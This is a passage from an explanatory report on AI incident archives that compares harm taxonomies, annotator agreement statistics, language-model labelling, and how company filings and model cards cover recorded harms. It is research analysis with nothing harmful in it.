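Hoffmann and Frase report that annotators disagreed more often about intangible harm and identified death most consistently. In one disputed case, a Scottish football club's automatic camera kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball, so viewers missed much of the match. Some people would call this a disappointment, and others would say the referee or the fans suffered emotional distress.

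The count also depends on the filter used. The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts* page lists 43 incidents with different treatment based on race, but only 37 of them meet CSET's full definition of AI harm.

### Labels for causes

CSET's labels describe what harm an incident caused, while the Goals, Methods, and Failures taxonomy, by Nikiforos Pittaras and Sean McGregor, describes why the incident happened. Its annotators record what the system was for, which techniques it used and what technical failure led to the harm.

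Annotators mark each answer as "known" or "potential", save the passage they relied on and explain their reasoning. For the Tesla that mistook the moon for a yellow traffic light, an annotator could mark the misidentification as known and a lack of similar images in the training data as a potential cause. If the company later published an investigation, an editor could change that cause to known or remove it.

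Labeling incidents by technical cause works well when a system failed, but annotators have no failure to record for deepfakes and other harms without a technical fault. Paeth and colleagues advise against applying the taxonomy to those incidents, so a search by technical cause will miss them.

Long-running incidents are also hard to label. A benefits system may go through several versions in ten years, each with its own methods and faults, so a single set of labels may not describe any of them accurately.

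### Comparing a death with a rights violation

Another project has brought back the severity score that CSET dropped. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) described a tool that uses a language model to label every entry in the AI Incident Database. The tool became the AI Incident Tracker, which is now part of the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from AI. The model scores the severity of each kind of harm in each incident from 1 to 5. Mylius began with ten kinds, adapted from CSET's, and the *AI Incident Tracker* page now lists 13, including psychological harm.

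MIT FutureTech, a research group, gave the ten-part scale to experts in a survey about future AI risks. Four of the scale's columns, slightly shortened, show how its levels work.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Differential treatment | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or noticeable bias | None, or limited restrictions |
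| 2 Minor | Moderate or severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Clear to systemic discrimination | Significant or severe restrictions affecting thousands |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Widespread or institutionalised discrimination | Major or widespread violations affecting thousands |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Systemic oppression, or conditions like apartheid | Systematic violations affecting up to millions |
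| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Systemic oppression worldwide | Complete abolition of rights |

The scale puts even severe injuries at level 2 if nobody dies. One death is enough for level 3, but a rights violation has to affect thousands of people to reach that level. A pedestrian killed by a self-driving car would therefore get the same score as thousands of families wrongly accused of fraud. One innocent person in jail would apparently stay at level 1, because rights violations also need thousands of victims to reach level 2.

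Mylius intends the scores to rank incidents only within one kind of harm, and does not claim that a given level means the same thing for different kinds. But people can easily use the scores to compare different kinds. The MIT AI Risk Repository lets visitors sort incidents by their highest score for any kind of harm, and MIT FutureTech told its experts to use the highest level when several kinds applied. Both practices treat level 3 as equally severe for every kind of harm, though nobody has shown that one death is as bad as thousands of rights violations.

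Even within one column, a single level can cover a wide range of harm, since one death and 99 deaths both score 3. Level 1 includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so counting level 1 scores does not show how many people suffered minor harm. The columns for discrimination and rights depend more on words such as "systemic" and "major", which two readers can easily interpret differently.

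### Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the percentage of cases in which two people chose the same label, but this can look high when one label is much more common than the others. For example, two annotators deciding whether each of 100 incidents involved psychological harm could agree on most of them just because both usually answer "no".

| | Annotator B: yes | Annotator B: no |
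|---|---|---|
| Annotator A: yes | 10 | 10 |
| Annotator A: no | 10 | 70 |

They agreed on 80 incidents. But each answered "no" 80% of the time, so they would have agreed in 68% of cases even if they had answered at random in those proportions. Both would have said "no" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of cases and "yes" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%.

Cohen's kappa measures how far they got beyond chance, as a share of how far they could have got. If P<sub>o</sub> is the observed agreement and P<sub>e</sub> is the agreement expected by chance:

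κ = (P<sub>o</sub> − P<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − P<sub>e</sub>) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. Researchers often call 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". Our two annotators agreed on 80% of the incidents, but their kappa is only "fair".

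Kappa also depends on how common the labels are. If each annotator had answered "yes" half the time and they had still agreed on 80 incidents, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa would have been 0.6. Kappa scores are therefore only roughly comparable between studies with different mixes of incidents.

The studies below use two related measures. Weighted kappa is for ordered scales and counts ratings of 2 and 3 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement but works with more than two coders. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions, and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones.

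### How well people agree

Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, labelled 1,331 incidents involving children, collected from the AI Incident Database, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor. Two members of the team labelled the incidents independently and then settled their disagreements. To measure agreement, the researchers compared the original labels for 150 randomly chosen incidents.

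Annotators agreed most on the kind of harm and least on a flag for cases in which the reports did not establish that harm had fully occurred. CSET had similar trouble distinguishing actual from potential harm. In 112 incidents, the reports did not contain enough information to assign any kind of harm to an individual child.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a much smaller test of the severity scale. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read ten incidents and rated each for ten kinds of harm. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.31, or "fair". Ten incidents are too few for a precise figure, but the result gives little reason to trust one person's severity scores.

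Engineers can be more consistent when they label technical causes. In *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), engineers sorted failures of AI services into four types, including infrastructure failures and operational failures. A repeat labelling of 31 cases gave a kappa of 0.89.

| Study | What people labelled | Incidents compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jiao and colleagues | Kind of harm | 150 | Alpha 0.73 |
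| Jiao and colleagues | What went wrong | 150 | Alpha 0.67 |
| Jiao and colleagues | Flag for unconfirmed harm | 150 | Kappa 0.58 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Severity of harm | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.31 |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Risk level under the EU's AI Act | 10 | Weighted kappa 0.56 |
| *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* | Technical cause | 31 | Kappa 0.89 |

An alpha of 0.73 is good enough for rough counts of different kinds of harm. But it averages over every kind, so coders could agree on nearly all the injuries and still disagree about much of the psychological harm. MIT's severity score has the same limitation because it pools the ratings for all ten kinds.

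There is limited evidence that people label harm less consistently than other features of an incident. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), three researchers applied a taxonomy of AI security incidents to five cases and disagreed most about harm. Two of them had much less background in the subject than the third, so better training might have reduced the disagreement. The study did not separate tangible from intangible harm.

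AIAAIC's harm taxonomy has also been tested extensively, but only by people who helped develop it. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues, 2024) divides harm into nine types and 69 narrower categories. The types include psychological harm, loss of autonomy, damage to reputation and violations of human rights. Annotators can give an incident as many labels as they need, and they mark each harm as actual or potential.

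Over nine rounds in early 2024, the group produced more than 1,000 annotations of 39 incidents. An online tool calculated Krippendorff's alpha for each incident, and the group revised definitions that had led to different answers. This is a good way to find confusing wording, but people who have spent weeks discussing a definition will probably agree about it more than newcomers would. Abercrombie and colleagues acknowledge that nobody outside the group had tested the taxonomy.

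### Language models as labellers

A language model can label thousands of incidents in the time a person needs for a few. MIT's pilot compared the labels from eight models with those the two reviewers had settled on after discussion. Several models agreed with the reviewers' settled labels on severity at least as well as the reviewers had agreed with each other.

That is a low standard, since the reviewers had scored only 0.31. The comparison also favours the models a little, because discussion should have removed some of the reviewers' individual mistakes. The agreed labels were therefore probably easier to match than either reviewer's first answers.

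The models did worse on risk levels under the EU's AI Act, where four of the eight performed below chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or exceeded the reviewers' level of agreement on every taxonomy. But they had developed the new instructions on the same ten incidents, so the improvement may not carry over to other incidents. They plan to test future versions on a separate set.

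In Mylius's earlier spot checks, the model's severity score differed from a person's by one or two points in roughly 20% of incidents. Such differences were more common in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. Because discrimination depends on wording and financial loss depends on numbers, severity scores are probably less reliable for harms to fairness than for lost money.

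The type of source matters too. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) had three language models vote on the labels for 6,297 software security incidents and 342 AI harms from AIAAIC. The security incidents came from technical advisories, and the AI harms from news summaries about matters such as discrimination and deepfakes. The study treats its counts of AI harms as less reliable than its counts of security incidents.

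Agreement between people and models also varies with the task. In *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, the researchers' labels overlapped with each other by about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1, but ChatGPT's overlapped with theirs by only about 0.55. In *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, a model agreed with each of two annotators (kappas of 0.84 and 0.88) more closely than they agreed with each other (0.76). Those labels described how organisations responded to incidents, which is usually easier to find in a news story than whether somebody suffered.

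Some projects have people correct a model's labels instead of labelling incidents from scratch. In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a set of 2,285 incidents this way. Two experts independently reviewed each incident, and the paper reports a kappa of 0.74 for their agreement. But both experts saw the model's suggestions, so any wrong label they both accepted would have raised the kappa.

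### Agreement is not correctness

High agreement shows that people apply a rule in the same way, but the rule or the source can still lead them to the wrong label. Suppose a news story reports that police wrongly arrested a woman after a false face match and released her the next day, but doesn't mention how she felt. Two annotators working from the story both record no psychological harm. They are both wrong, because she has since been too frightened to leave home.

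A researcher could check injury labels against hospital records, but the closest equivalent for distress is usually the person's own account, which often never reaches the archive. Jiao and colleagues note that their 1,331 incidents include no child's own account, because all the information came through journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms. Adding more annotators would not help, since they would all read the same incomplete reports.

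Rules that improve agreement can make this problem worse. AIAAIC's annotators mark a harm as actual only if a source explicitly states that it occurred. CSET's annotators record discrimination only if there is clear evidence of it. Both rules are easy to apply and prevent guesswork, but they miss people whose harm nobody documented. They can also lead annotators to record a false claim if a source states it confidently enough.

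Correctly applied labels can still mislead users. Jiao and colleagues give each incident one label for harm to an individual. When a 14-year-old died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot, they labelled the harm as physical because of the outcome. They chose loss of autonomy for a student whom police handcuffed after a weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, because there was no bodily injury. Both choices are reasonable, but anyone who filtered for psychological harm would miss the suicide. AIAAIC avoids this problem by allowing several labels per incident.

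People can also disagree about a label without either side being mistaken. In the case of the bald referee, the two sides may have understood the facts equally well and differed about what counts as harm. If an archive publishes only the label they settled on, readers cannot tell that the case was disputed. Publishing both original answers would let readers decide whether to include the case.

A better test of correctness would be to interview people affected by a sample of incidents and compare their accounts with the labels. This would be slow and expensive, and some people would not want to talk, but it could show how often annotators overlook psychological harm even when they agree with each other.

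## What existing records contain and what companies leave out

Labels for kinds of harm are reliable enough for rough counts. In every published count, physical injury accounts for a minority of incidents in the public records, usually about a fifth. Companies' filings to investors cover technical failures much better than harm to the public, and the notes developers publish with their models rarely mention fraud.

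### The mix of harms

Researchers most often sort incidents by the seven risk domains of the MIT AI Risk Repository, and two counts of incidents in the AI Incident Database use these domains. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to sort the 869 incidents in the database in January 2025. The database's undated *MIT* page gives totals for 988 incidents, also sorted by a language model.

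| Risk domain | 869 incidents, January 2025 | 988 incidents, undated |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 22% | 29% |
| System failures and limitations | 24% | 26% |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 27% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 13% | 11% |
| Privacy and security | 8% | 8% |
| Everything else | 6% | 4% |

Discrimination and toxic content ranked first in one count and third in the other. Malicious use is mostly fraud, scams and targeted manipulation, which account for 193 of the 988 incidents.

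Malicious use is even more common among the 9,001 incidents, up to September 2026, that Allmendinger and colleagues collected from the three large archives. It accounts for 43% of them, compared with 13% for system failures. About two-thirds of the 9,001 incidents appear only in the OECD's monitor, so the difference may reflect the choice of archive as much as any real change in AI incidents.

Fraud's share of incidents in the AI Incident Database also rose every year between 2021 and 2025, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the AI Incident Tracker. Systems that generate images, voices or video now account for around half of reported incidents. In *How is AI harming us?*, the initiative reports that the tracker covers 1,600 incidents and advises readers to treat its trends as indicative, because reporting is voluntary and nobody has yet validated the labels systematically.

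Recent additions to the AI Incident Database include few disputes about work and prices. Five of the 148 incidents that editors added between May and July 2026 were listed under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms, such as the scoring of job applicants and AI-assisted layoffs (AI Incident Database, 2026). Another 12 involved privacy, identity, reputation or fake media without a fraud motive.

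The largest collection has yet another mix. RiskNet, the dataset by Zhang and colleagues, contains 54,386 incidents that software assembled from news reports. Its most common categories are:

- lack of capability or robustness (20%)
- cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (18%)
- fraud, scams and manipulation (12%)
- false or misleading information (11%)
- attacks on AI systems and weaknesses in their security (9%)
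- loss of privacy (6%)

Unfair discrimination is not on this list, so its share must be below 6%, compared with 12% in the AI Incident Database's count of 988. Two-thirds of the reports behind RiskNet's incidents come from a commercial collection of negative Chinese news about AI, and Chinese newspapers may choose different stories from American ones, so the lower share doesn't mean that discrimination is rarer than the smaller database suggests.

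RiskNet's labels are also rough. On a test set, the model that labelled the full collection scored 0.58 for these narrow categories, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The software tends to split one incident into several, and in another test it counted 351 known incidents as 476. If it split incidents at the same rate across the full collection, the real number would be nearer 40,000.

### What a record of physical incidents would keep

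If the AI Incident Database had admitted only physical safety incidents, it would have left out 83 of the 100 incidents annotated under the first taxonomy from CSET, the Georgetown centre. According to the database, annotators labelled the other 17 as harming physical health or safety, and people died in eight. These labels give the clearest estimate of what a narrower record would contain.

It might have left out slightly fewer incidents if its editors had also accepted physical damage that put nobody in danger. Property damage is not among the five most common labels, and the fifth has 12 incidents, so including property damage would add at most 12 and bring the total to no more than 29.

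A record limited to any other single kind of harm would have been just as small. Annotators found harm to social or political systems in 19 incidents, psychological harm in 18, harm to civil liberties in 16 and financial harm in 12. Some incidents have more than one of these labels. Harm fell unevenly by race in 23 incidents, more than the number involving physical health or safety.

These 100 incidents date from before the rise of generative AI, so the share may have changed since. Paligo, a Swedish company that sells technical documentation software, analysed 1,406 incidents recorded up to March 2026. Paligo's *The Anatomy of Harmful AI* puts physical safety at 20%, financial loss at 16%, psychological harm at 14% and violations of civil liberties at 13%. PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site, reports that Paligo used the database's own labels where they existed and searched for keywords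 where they did not. Only a small part of the database had human labels for harm in 2024, so most of these figures probably depend on keyword searches, which can easily misclassify incidents, for example by counting a "crash" in share prices as a car crash.

| Labels used | Incidents | Physical incidents | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET's first taxonomy, deaths only | 100 | 8 | 8% |
| CSET's first taxonomy, physical health or safety | 100 | 17 | 17% |
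| The same, with property damage | 100 | 29 at most | 29% at most |
| Paligo's labels and keywords | 1,406 | About 280 | 20% |
| MIT's risk domains | 988 | No such label | Unknown |

Excluding the count of deaths, a record limited to physical harm would keep between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the incidents. The AI Incident Database's own early tally of 24% falls within that range.

MIT's domains can't be used to work out what share of incidents caused physical harm because, as Mylius points out, they sort incidents by type of risk rather than type of harm. A car that fails to detect a pedestrian and a chatbot that gets a sum wrong both count as system failures. Counting every system failure as physical harm would give a share of 26% for the 988 incidents and 13% for the pooled 9,001. The true share could be higher than either figure, since people can also be injured through misuse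 or by relying too much on a machine, which fall under other domains.

Among the incidents that met the full definition of AI harm in CSET's second taxonomy, the AI Incident Database lists 21 in transport and storage, the sector where one would expect most crashes, and 37 with different treatment based on race. A rule that admitted only the crashes would have excluded the incidents involving race, one of the largest groups in the archive.

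### Users and bystanders

Incidents can be divided by whether the victim was using the system, as well as by kind of harm. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied this in 499 incidents involving systems that produce text, images, audio or video. They drew on the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, and left out the OECD's monitor because software compiles it and its definition of an incident is broader.

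Two researchers practised on a tenth of the incidents together. They coded the rest separately, then met to settle every disagreement. For each incident they recorded up to two kinds of victim, up to two harms and every failure that seemed to contribute.

Most of the incidents harmed people or groups who had not chosen to use the system, such as a woman whose face appeared in a pornographic deepfake. The most common category was harm to autonomy, which includes impersonation, and all but one of those cases harmed a person or organisation other than the user. Political and economic harms fell on society in all but one case. Only damage to reputation tended to fall on people or organisations using or supplying the system.

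Most of the causes Li and colleagues identified were human. They counted problems with how people used a system 301 times, compared with 118 for its development and testing, 112 for its design and 9 for its release. These figures add up to more than the 499 incidents because an incident could have several causes. The most common single cause was malicious use (198 cases), followed by the way developers collected and used data (86), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80) and false statements by a model (56).

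Some of the bystanders were organisations, such as several magazines that closed their online submission pages because AI-written stories had overwhelmed their editors. A record of only injuries and malfunctions would leave this out, because nobody was injured and no software broke.

An earlier analysis by Velázquez and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. It covered 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI and found that the great majority harmed the person using the system, mostly without malice. Li and colleagues think generative AI does harm differently because a deepfake usually targets someone other than the user. That is plausible, but Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify the incidents, and a car's passenger or a rejected applicant can count as a user or a bystander depending on the classification rules.

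Two coding rules may also have affected the result. When a report did not establish whether harm had occurred, the coders assumed the worst case. For example, when a chatbot persuaded a woman to have her dog put down, they treated the decision as a mistake. When an incident involved more than two harms, they kept the most severe. They judged severity partly by how many people a harm could affect, which would favour harm to society over harm to one user.

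The archives may also miss harm to users. Li and colleagues note that both archives define an incident as a single event, so harms that build up slowly, such as isolation, psychological addiction and the loss of critical thinking, rarely appear. These harms would fall mainly on the people who use chatbots most. Although the study is good evidence that bystanders suffer many of the recorded harms, it is therefore weak evidence that users suffer few harms.

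The bystanders matter most for the question of scope. A customer can complain to the company whose product failed them, which gives the company a record of the problem, but someone shown in a deepfake may not know which company's software made it.

### Why counts are not rates

Booth (2026) wrote in *TIME* that reports of AI incidents rose 50% in a year. We can't tell from this count whether AI became 50% more dangerous without also knowing how much people used it.

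Suppose a chatbot seriously harms one user in a million each year. If it grows from 100 million users to 150 million, the number of people harmed each year rises from 100 to 150, but the risk to each user stays the same. An insurer or regulator trying to calculate that risk would need the number of users, which no incident archive collects.

The OECD offers a partial substitute for a rate of harm by comparing incidents with all news about AI. Incidents seem to be getting more media attention, but the OECD (2025) notes that they have fallen as a share of AI news. This share is not a rate of harm, because more articles about AI companies' stock prices would lower it even if the number of injuries stayed the same.

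Shares of the archive can also mislead, because a category's share can fall while its number of incidents rises. The MIT AI Risk Initiative found that the proportion of incidents due to a lack of capability or robustness fell between 2021 and 2025. If an archive has 50 such failures among 100 incidents one year and 80 among 400 a few years later, their share has dropped from 50% to 20%, but there are 30 more of them. Growth in fraud incidents alone could cause such a drop in share.

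Most of what enters these archives comes from news coverage, so their contents shift with journalists' interests. The AI Incident Database's analysis of its own reports found that early coverage was mainly about racism and sexism in popular search engines. Robots and self-driving cars became prominent between 2015 and 2018. After that, coverage of self-driving cars kept growing while coverage of robots declined sharply. That decline is not evidence that robots had become safe. The AI Incident Database (2026) attributed the many deepfake scams among its additions in early 2026 partly to their prominence in the news.

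The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) is also limited to media reports, as its title indicates. It sorts the monitor's entries into 14 themes, including child safety, privacy and health, and describes how each theme's share of coverage rose, fell or fluctuated.

Li and colleagues suspect that the press overreports deepfakes, which are sensational and easy to understand. They expect it to underreport the secret use of AI at work or in universities, as well as problems that companies find during development.

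Even among incidents that reach the press, coverage is very uneven. In RiskNet, 30% of incidents (16,197) have a single report, while the most heavily covered has 151. Each of those single-report incidents might have been missing from the archive if one outlet had passed over the story. The archive cannot show how many incidents no outlet reported.

Late discovery, as in the Dutch benefits scandal, lowers the counts for recent years. Where Allmendinger and colleagues knew both when the harm began and the archive's date for the incident, the archive's date was a median of 117 days later, and for a quarter of these incidents it was more than 485 days later. Reports of incidents that began in the second half of 2026 will keep arriving for some time.

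The archives also count different kinds of event. The OECD's monitor counts hazards as well as incidents, so its total is not comparable with those of the other two archives. Zhang and colleagues found 777,100 news reports related to AI risk, but only about a third contained enough detail to identify an event.

Changes of method can also look like trends. The OECD switched to labelling entries with language models in November 2024 and is relabelling its older entries the same way. Until it finishes, part of any change in its data around that date may come from the new labelling method.

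### What companies tell investors

Companies are another possible source besides newspapers, and they know more about their own systems than any reporter does. US law already requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the financial markets regulator, to describe their material risks in regular filings, and they may face legal liability for misleading statements.

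Under the standard of financial materiality, a risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold a company's shares. Defenders of this standard argue that harm to other people eventually costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers, so investors will hear about it.

Impact materiality is a wider standard, under which a company should disclose serious risks to the people its activities affect, even if those risks never cost it anything. In November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%. This threatened the outlets' survival but would barely affect the accounts of Alphabet, Google's owner, so it could be material for its impact without being material to investors. Double materiality requires companies to report both risks to people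 and financial risks that matter to investors. European sustainability reporting follows this standard, but none of its ten topics specifically addresses AI.

Allmendinger and colleagues tested how much of the harm recorded in public archives is reported to investors. They identified the companies that had provided or used the AI system in each of their 9,001 incidents, and found 328 that file with the SEC. They collected 18,229 of these companies' filings from 2015 to September 2026: 3,334 annual reports, 7,604 quarterly reports and 7,291 notices of particular events.

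A language model sorted both the incidents and the filings' warnings about AI into the 24 narrower risk types of the MIT repository. For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check whether the company had warned of that type of risk before the harm occurred, and whether it did so in its next regular filing. They could not check another 6,771 incidents that involved no company registered with the SEC, or 329 that lacked a suitable filing before or after the event.

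| Was the risk type in the company's filings? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only afterwards | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Half of the incidents were therefore of a type that the company had not disclosed at either point. Filings covered the risk types of 67% of system failures, meaning errors, unreliable performance and security attacks. They covered only 2% (four of 169) of what the researchers call social system harms: disinformation and surveillance, damage to the supply of reliable information, and concentration of power.

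How often companies left out the risk type also varied with who was harmed. They had left it out in 41% of incidents that harmed individuals or organisations, 53% of those that harmed groups and 78% of those that harmed society.

### Bias has entered the filings, but mostly in general terms

Coverage of harm to fairness falls between these extremes and has changed quickly. Allmendinger and colleagues looked separately at discrimination and toxic content that affected groups or society, leaving out economic harm. Company filings omitted the relevant risk type for 85% of these incidents before 2024, but for only 3% since. The study therefore doesn't support the claim that companies still hide bias from investors.

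Companies' disclosures may be very general, though. In 2018 a researcher found that Microsoft's face analysis software assigned more negative emotions to the faces of Black basketball players than to those of white players. The study counts this risk as disclosed because Microsoft had already warned investors that datasets might "contain biased information". An investor who read that warning would not have learned which product was biased or against whom.

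Companies seldom add such warnings because of an incident of their own. Companies began to disclose a type of risk on 972 occasions, and only 6% of these came within a year of a similar incident at the same company. Most followed the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The share of companies that mentioned any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Companies apparently wrote more about AI because it was being widely discussed.

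The filings contain even less information about events. Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or 1.7%. Once a company had disclosed a risk, it usually left the passage unchanged in its next filing or edited it without adding anything about that risk.

Company filings can also leave out risks of physical injury. Tesla had warned of the relevant risk before 93% of its incidents, mostly because it tells investors that drivers may crash while using its driver-assistance features. Amazon had done so in only 8 of 150 cases, although some of them involved injured workers. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that a single incident is too small to matter to investors in a company of Amazon's size. If that is right, disclosure depends on what an incident costs the company, even when someone is physically injured.

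Even when companies disclose a system failure, they tend to describe only the harm to themselves. Of 383 disclosed incidents in the domain of system failures and limitations, 245 were matched to passages that mentioned only harm to the company, such as lost revenue or damage to its reputation.

### How far to trust the comparison

The researchers checked whether companies that disclose many risks would match many incidents by chance. They shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year and repeated this 1,000 times. In the shuffled data, companies had disclosed an average of 54% of system failures and 29% of social system harms beforehand. The real figures were 62% and 1%, so chance does not explain why the social harms are missing from companies' disclosures.

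A few large companies do not explain the disclosure gap either. Thirteen companies had both system failures and social system harms, and within that group the gap was 52 percentage points, compared with 61 overall. Alphabet had previously disclosed the risk type for 66% of its system failures and none of its social system harms. The gap changed little when the incidents were dated differently.

Two language models also compared 94 of the matched incidents with the relevant passages. Each classified 89 of the incidents as involving a harm that the passage described, though nearly half of those matches relied on a general statement about the company's AI.

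The 2% result changed most when the researchers repeated the comparison with broader risk categories. This table leaves out the seven incidents for which companies had dropped the risk type from their filings.

| What counted as a match | System failures missed | Social system harms missed |
|---|---|---|
| Same one of 24 risk types | 33% | 98% |
| Same one of 7 risk domains | 33% | 58% |
| Any harm from AI | 20% | 33% |

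Allmendinger and colleagues prefer the 24 types because the broader domains combine different harms. For example, if a company warns that its chatbot may be inaccurate, the seven-domain version counts this as a warning about damage to the whole supply of reliable information. That is a good reason to prefer the 24 types, and companies cover social harms less well at every level of detail. But the gap shrinks from 65 percentage points to 13 with the broader domains, so it is safer to say that companies rarely name these harms than that investors have no warning of them.

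The comparison also covers an unrepresentative part of the archives. Malicious use makes up 43% of the 9,001 incidents but 8% of the 1,901, largely because nobody has identified a responsible company in many deepfake and fraud cases. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents. The comparison excludes private companies, including OpenAI, which had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

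The study cannot establish that any company broke the law. Whether a risk is material depends on the company's whole business, and the researchers had the companies' disclosures but not the cost of each incident. A company that left out a risk may have lost nothing from it, or may have not disclosed a real expense.

### What developers write about their models

Developers also write for audiences other than investors. They publish model cards, short documents that describe a model's purpose and limits for potential users. A developer has no reason to leave a risk out of a model card just because it would not affect the share price.

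Rao and colleagues collected 461,181 model cards from Hugging Face in July 2024. Only 64,116, or 14%, had a section on risks. Of those sections, 52,983 contained only the template's request for details. After removing copies, the researchers had 2,672 cards with original text about risks, from which they compiled 2,863 distinct risks.

They compared the risks in the cards with the 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database.

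| Risk domain | Share of risks in model cards | Share of recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

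Developers who wrote about risks at all wrote most often about bias and neglected misuse. One video model's card listed the risk that it "outputs realistic faces", which could be a warning about deepfake fraud or just a description of the product.

Academic researchers overlook different risks. In the MIT repository's collection of 967 risks from published frameworks, 17% concern malicious use, which is closer to its share of incidents. Another 18% concern social, economic and environmental harm, more than four times its share of incidents. Rao and colleagues do not think this emphasis is misplaced, because such harms take longer to appear and are harder for journalists to trace.

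These percentages compare different things. The incidents include car crashes and warehouse accidents, while 62% of the models on Hugging Face work with language. Rao and colleagues also counted repeated mentions, and developers who adapt an existing model often copy its risk section, so a few popular cards may have a large influence. Each column adds up to about 100%, so a developer who writes at length about bias will appear to neglect fraud even if the card covers both.

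Still, the model cards and the filings have different gaps. Developers wrote a lot about bias when most companies' filings were only beginning to mention it. Misuse makes up only 4% of the risks in model cards, whereas the filings covered the type of risk involved in more than half of the fraud and cyberattack incidents. The filings' main gap on misuse is disinformation and surveillance, a type of risk they missed in 97% of incidents.

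### Whether the gaps call for broad public records

The obvious objection is that the SEC requires filings to protect investors, so the system is working as designed when filings omit harm to Turkish newspapers. Allmendinger and colleagues accept that companies have no reason to report such a harm in a filing if it poses no financial risk. On this view, the study shows a limit of securities law and is of little use to the editors of an incident archive.

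Using the comparison to defend a broad scope is also somewhat circular, because the study could count a social harm as missing from the filings only if a public archive had already recorded it as an incident. If the archives had included only injuries and malfunctions, the study would have found a much smaller gap, even though the Turkish outlets would have lost just as many readers. The comparison shows that archives and filings differ in scope, but defending either scope requires a separate argument.

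The study shows that companies' own disclosures would not cover everything a narrow public archive leaves out, so they can't justify keeping the archive narrow. Discrimination and privacy harms can appear in company filings because an identifiable person can complain or sue, and the company then has a cost to report. Disinformation usually gives no individual a claim, so if public archives also left it out, the main remaining record would be news coverage scattered across thousands of outlets.

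The evidence supports having public records more strongly than it supports making them broad. Companies reported fewer than 2% of the matched incidents of any kind, so even an archive devoted to injuries could not rely on company reports and would still need newspapers, courts and regulators.

Governments could instead make companies disclose particular harms. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research on American mines, where injuries fell after operators had to include their safety records in financial filings. They also favour fines, which would turn a harm to the public into a financial risk that investors want to know about. Both methods could work for fairness and wellbeing, but a government has to decide which harms to cover before it can write the rule. The broad archives are one of the few places where it could find harms that no company has yet had a reason to report.

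## What broad and narrow records can be used for

A broad archive can help a government choose which harms to regulate, but a road-safety agency comparing two robotaxi fleets would get more from a narrow one that describes every crash in the same way. Older industries such as aviation have decades of evidence on how people use incident records. For AI, the evidence is mainly research projects, one university class and an attempt by insurers to measure risk.

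### The four intended users

The AI Incident Database's founders expected product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers to use it. The Partnership on AI gave an example for each, and a rule admitting only physical injuries would have excluded most of the incidents in those examples.

If an archive recorded only physical harm, the product manager planning a video recommender for children would lose the YouTube Kids case and almost every other relevant incident, because software that suggests videos seldom injures anyone directly.

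The risk officer in the example works for a social network that is about to launch automatic translation. In 2020 a search for "translate" found 40 reports, including some about the user whose "good morning" was translated as "attack them". The Partnership on AI thought that no technology at the time could prevent this sort of mistake, but after reading the reports the risk officer could take a simple precaution, such as telling readers that a machine had translated the text. An archive limited to physical harms would leave out this incident because the mistranslation caused an arrest rather than an injury.

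An engineer working on self-driving cars would lose the least from using a narrow record. It would still include all the crashes and would mainly leave out odd cases, such as that of the woman whose picture on a bus fooled a camera.

Researchers who study crashes would lose little if the record were narrow, but those who study fairness would lose almost all their data. The Partnership on AI hoped that researchers could show how the rate of incidents changed over time, and it used policing as its example. The database had 14 policing incidents in 2020. Even the full list could not provide a rate, because nobody had counted how often the police used the software.

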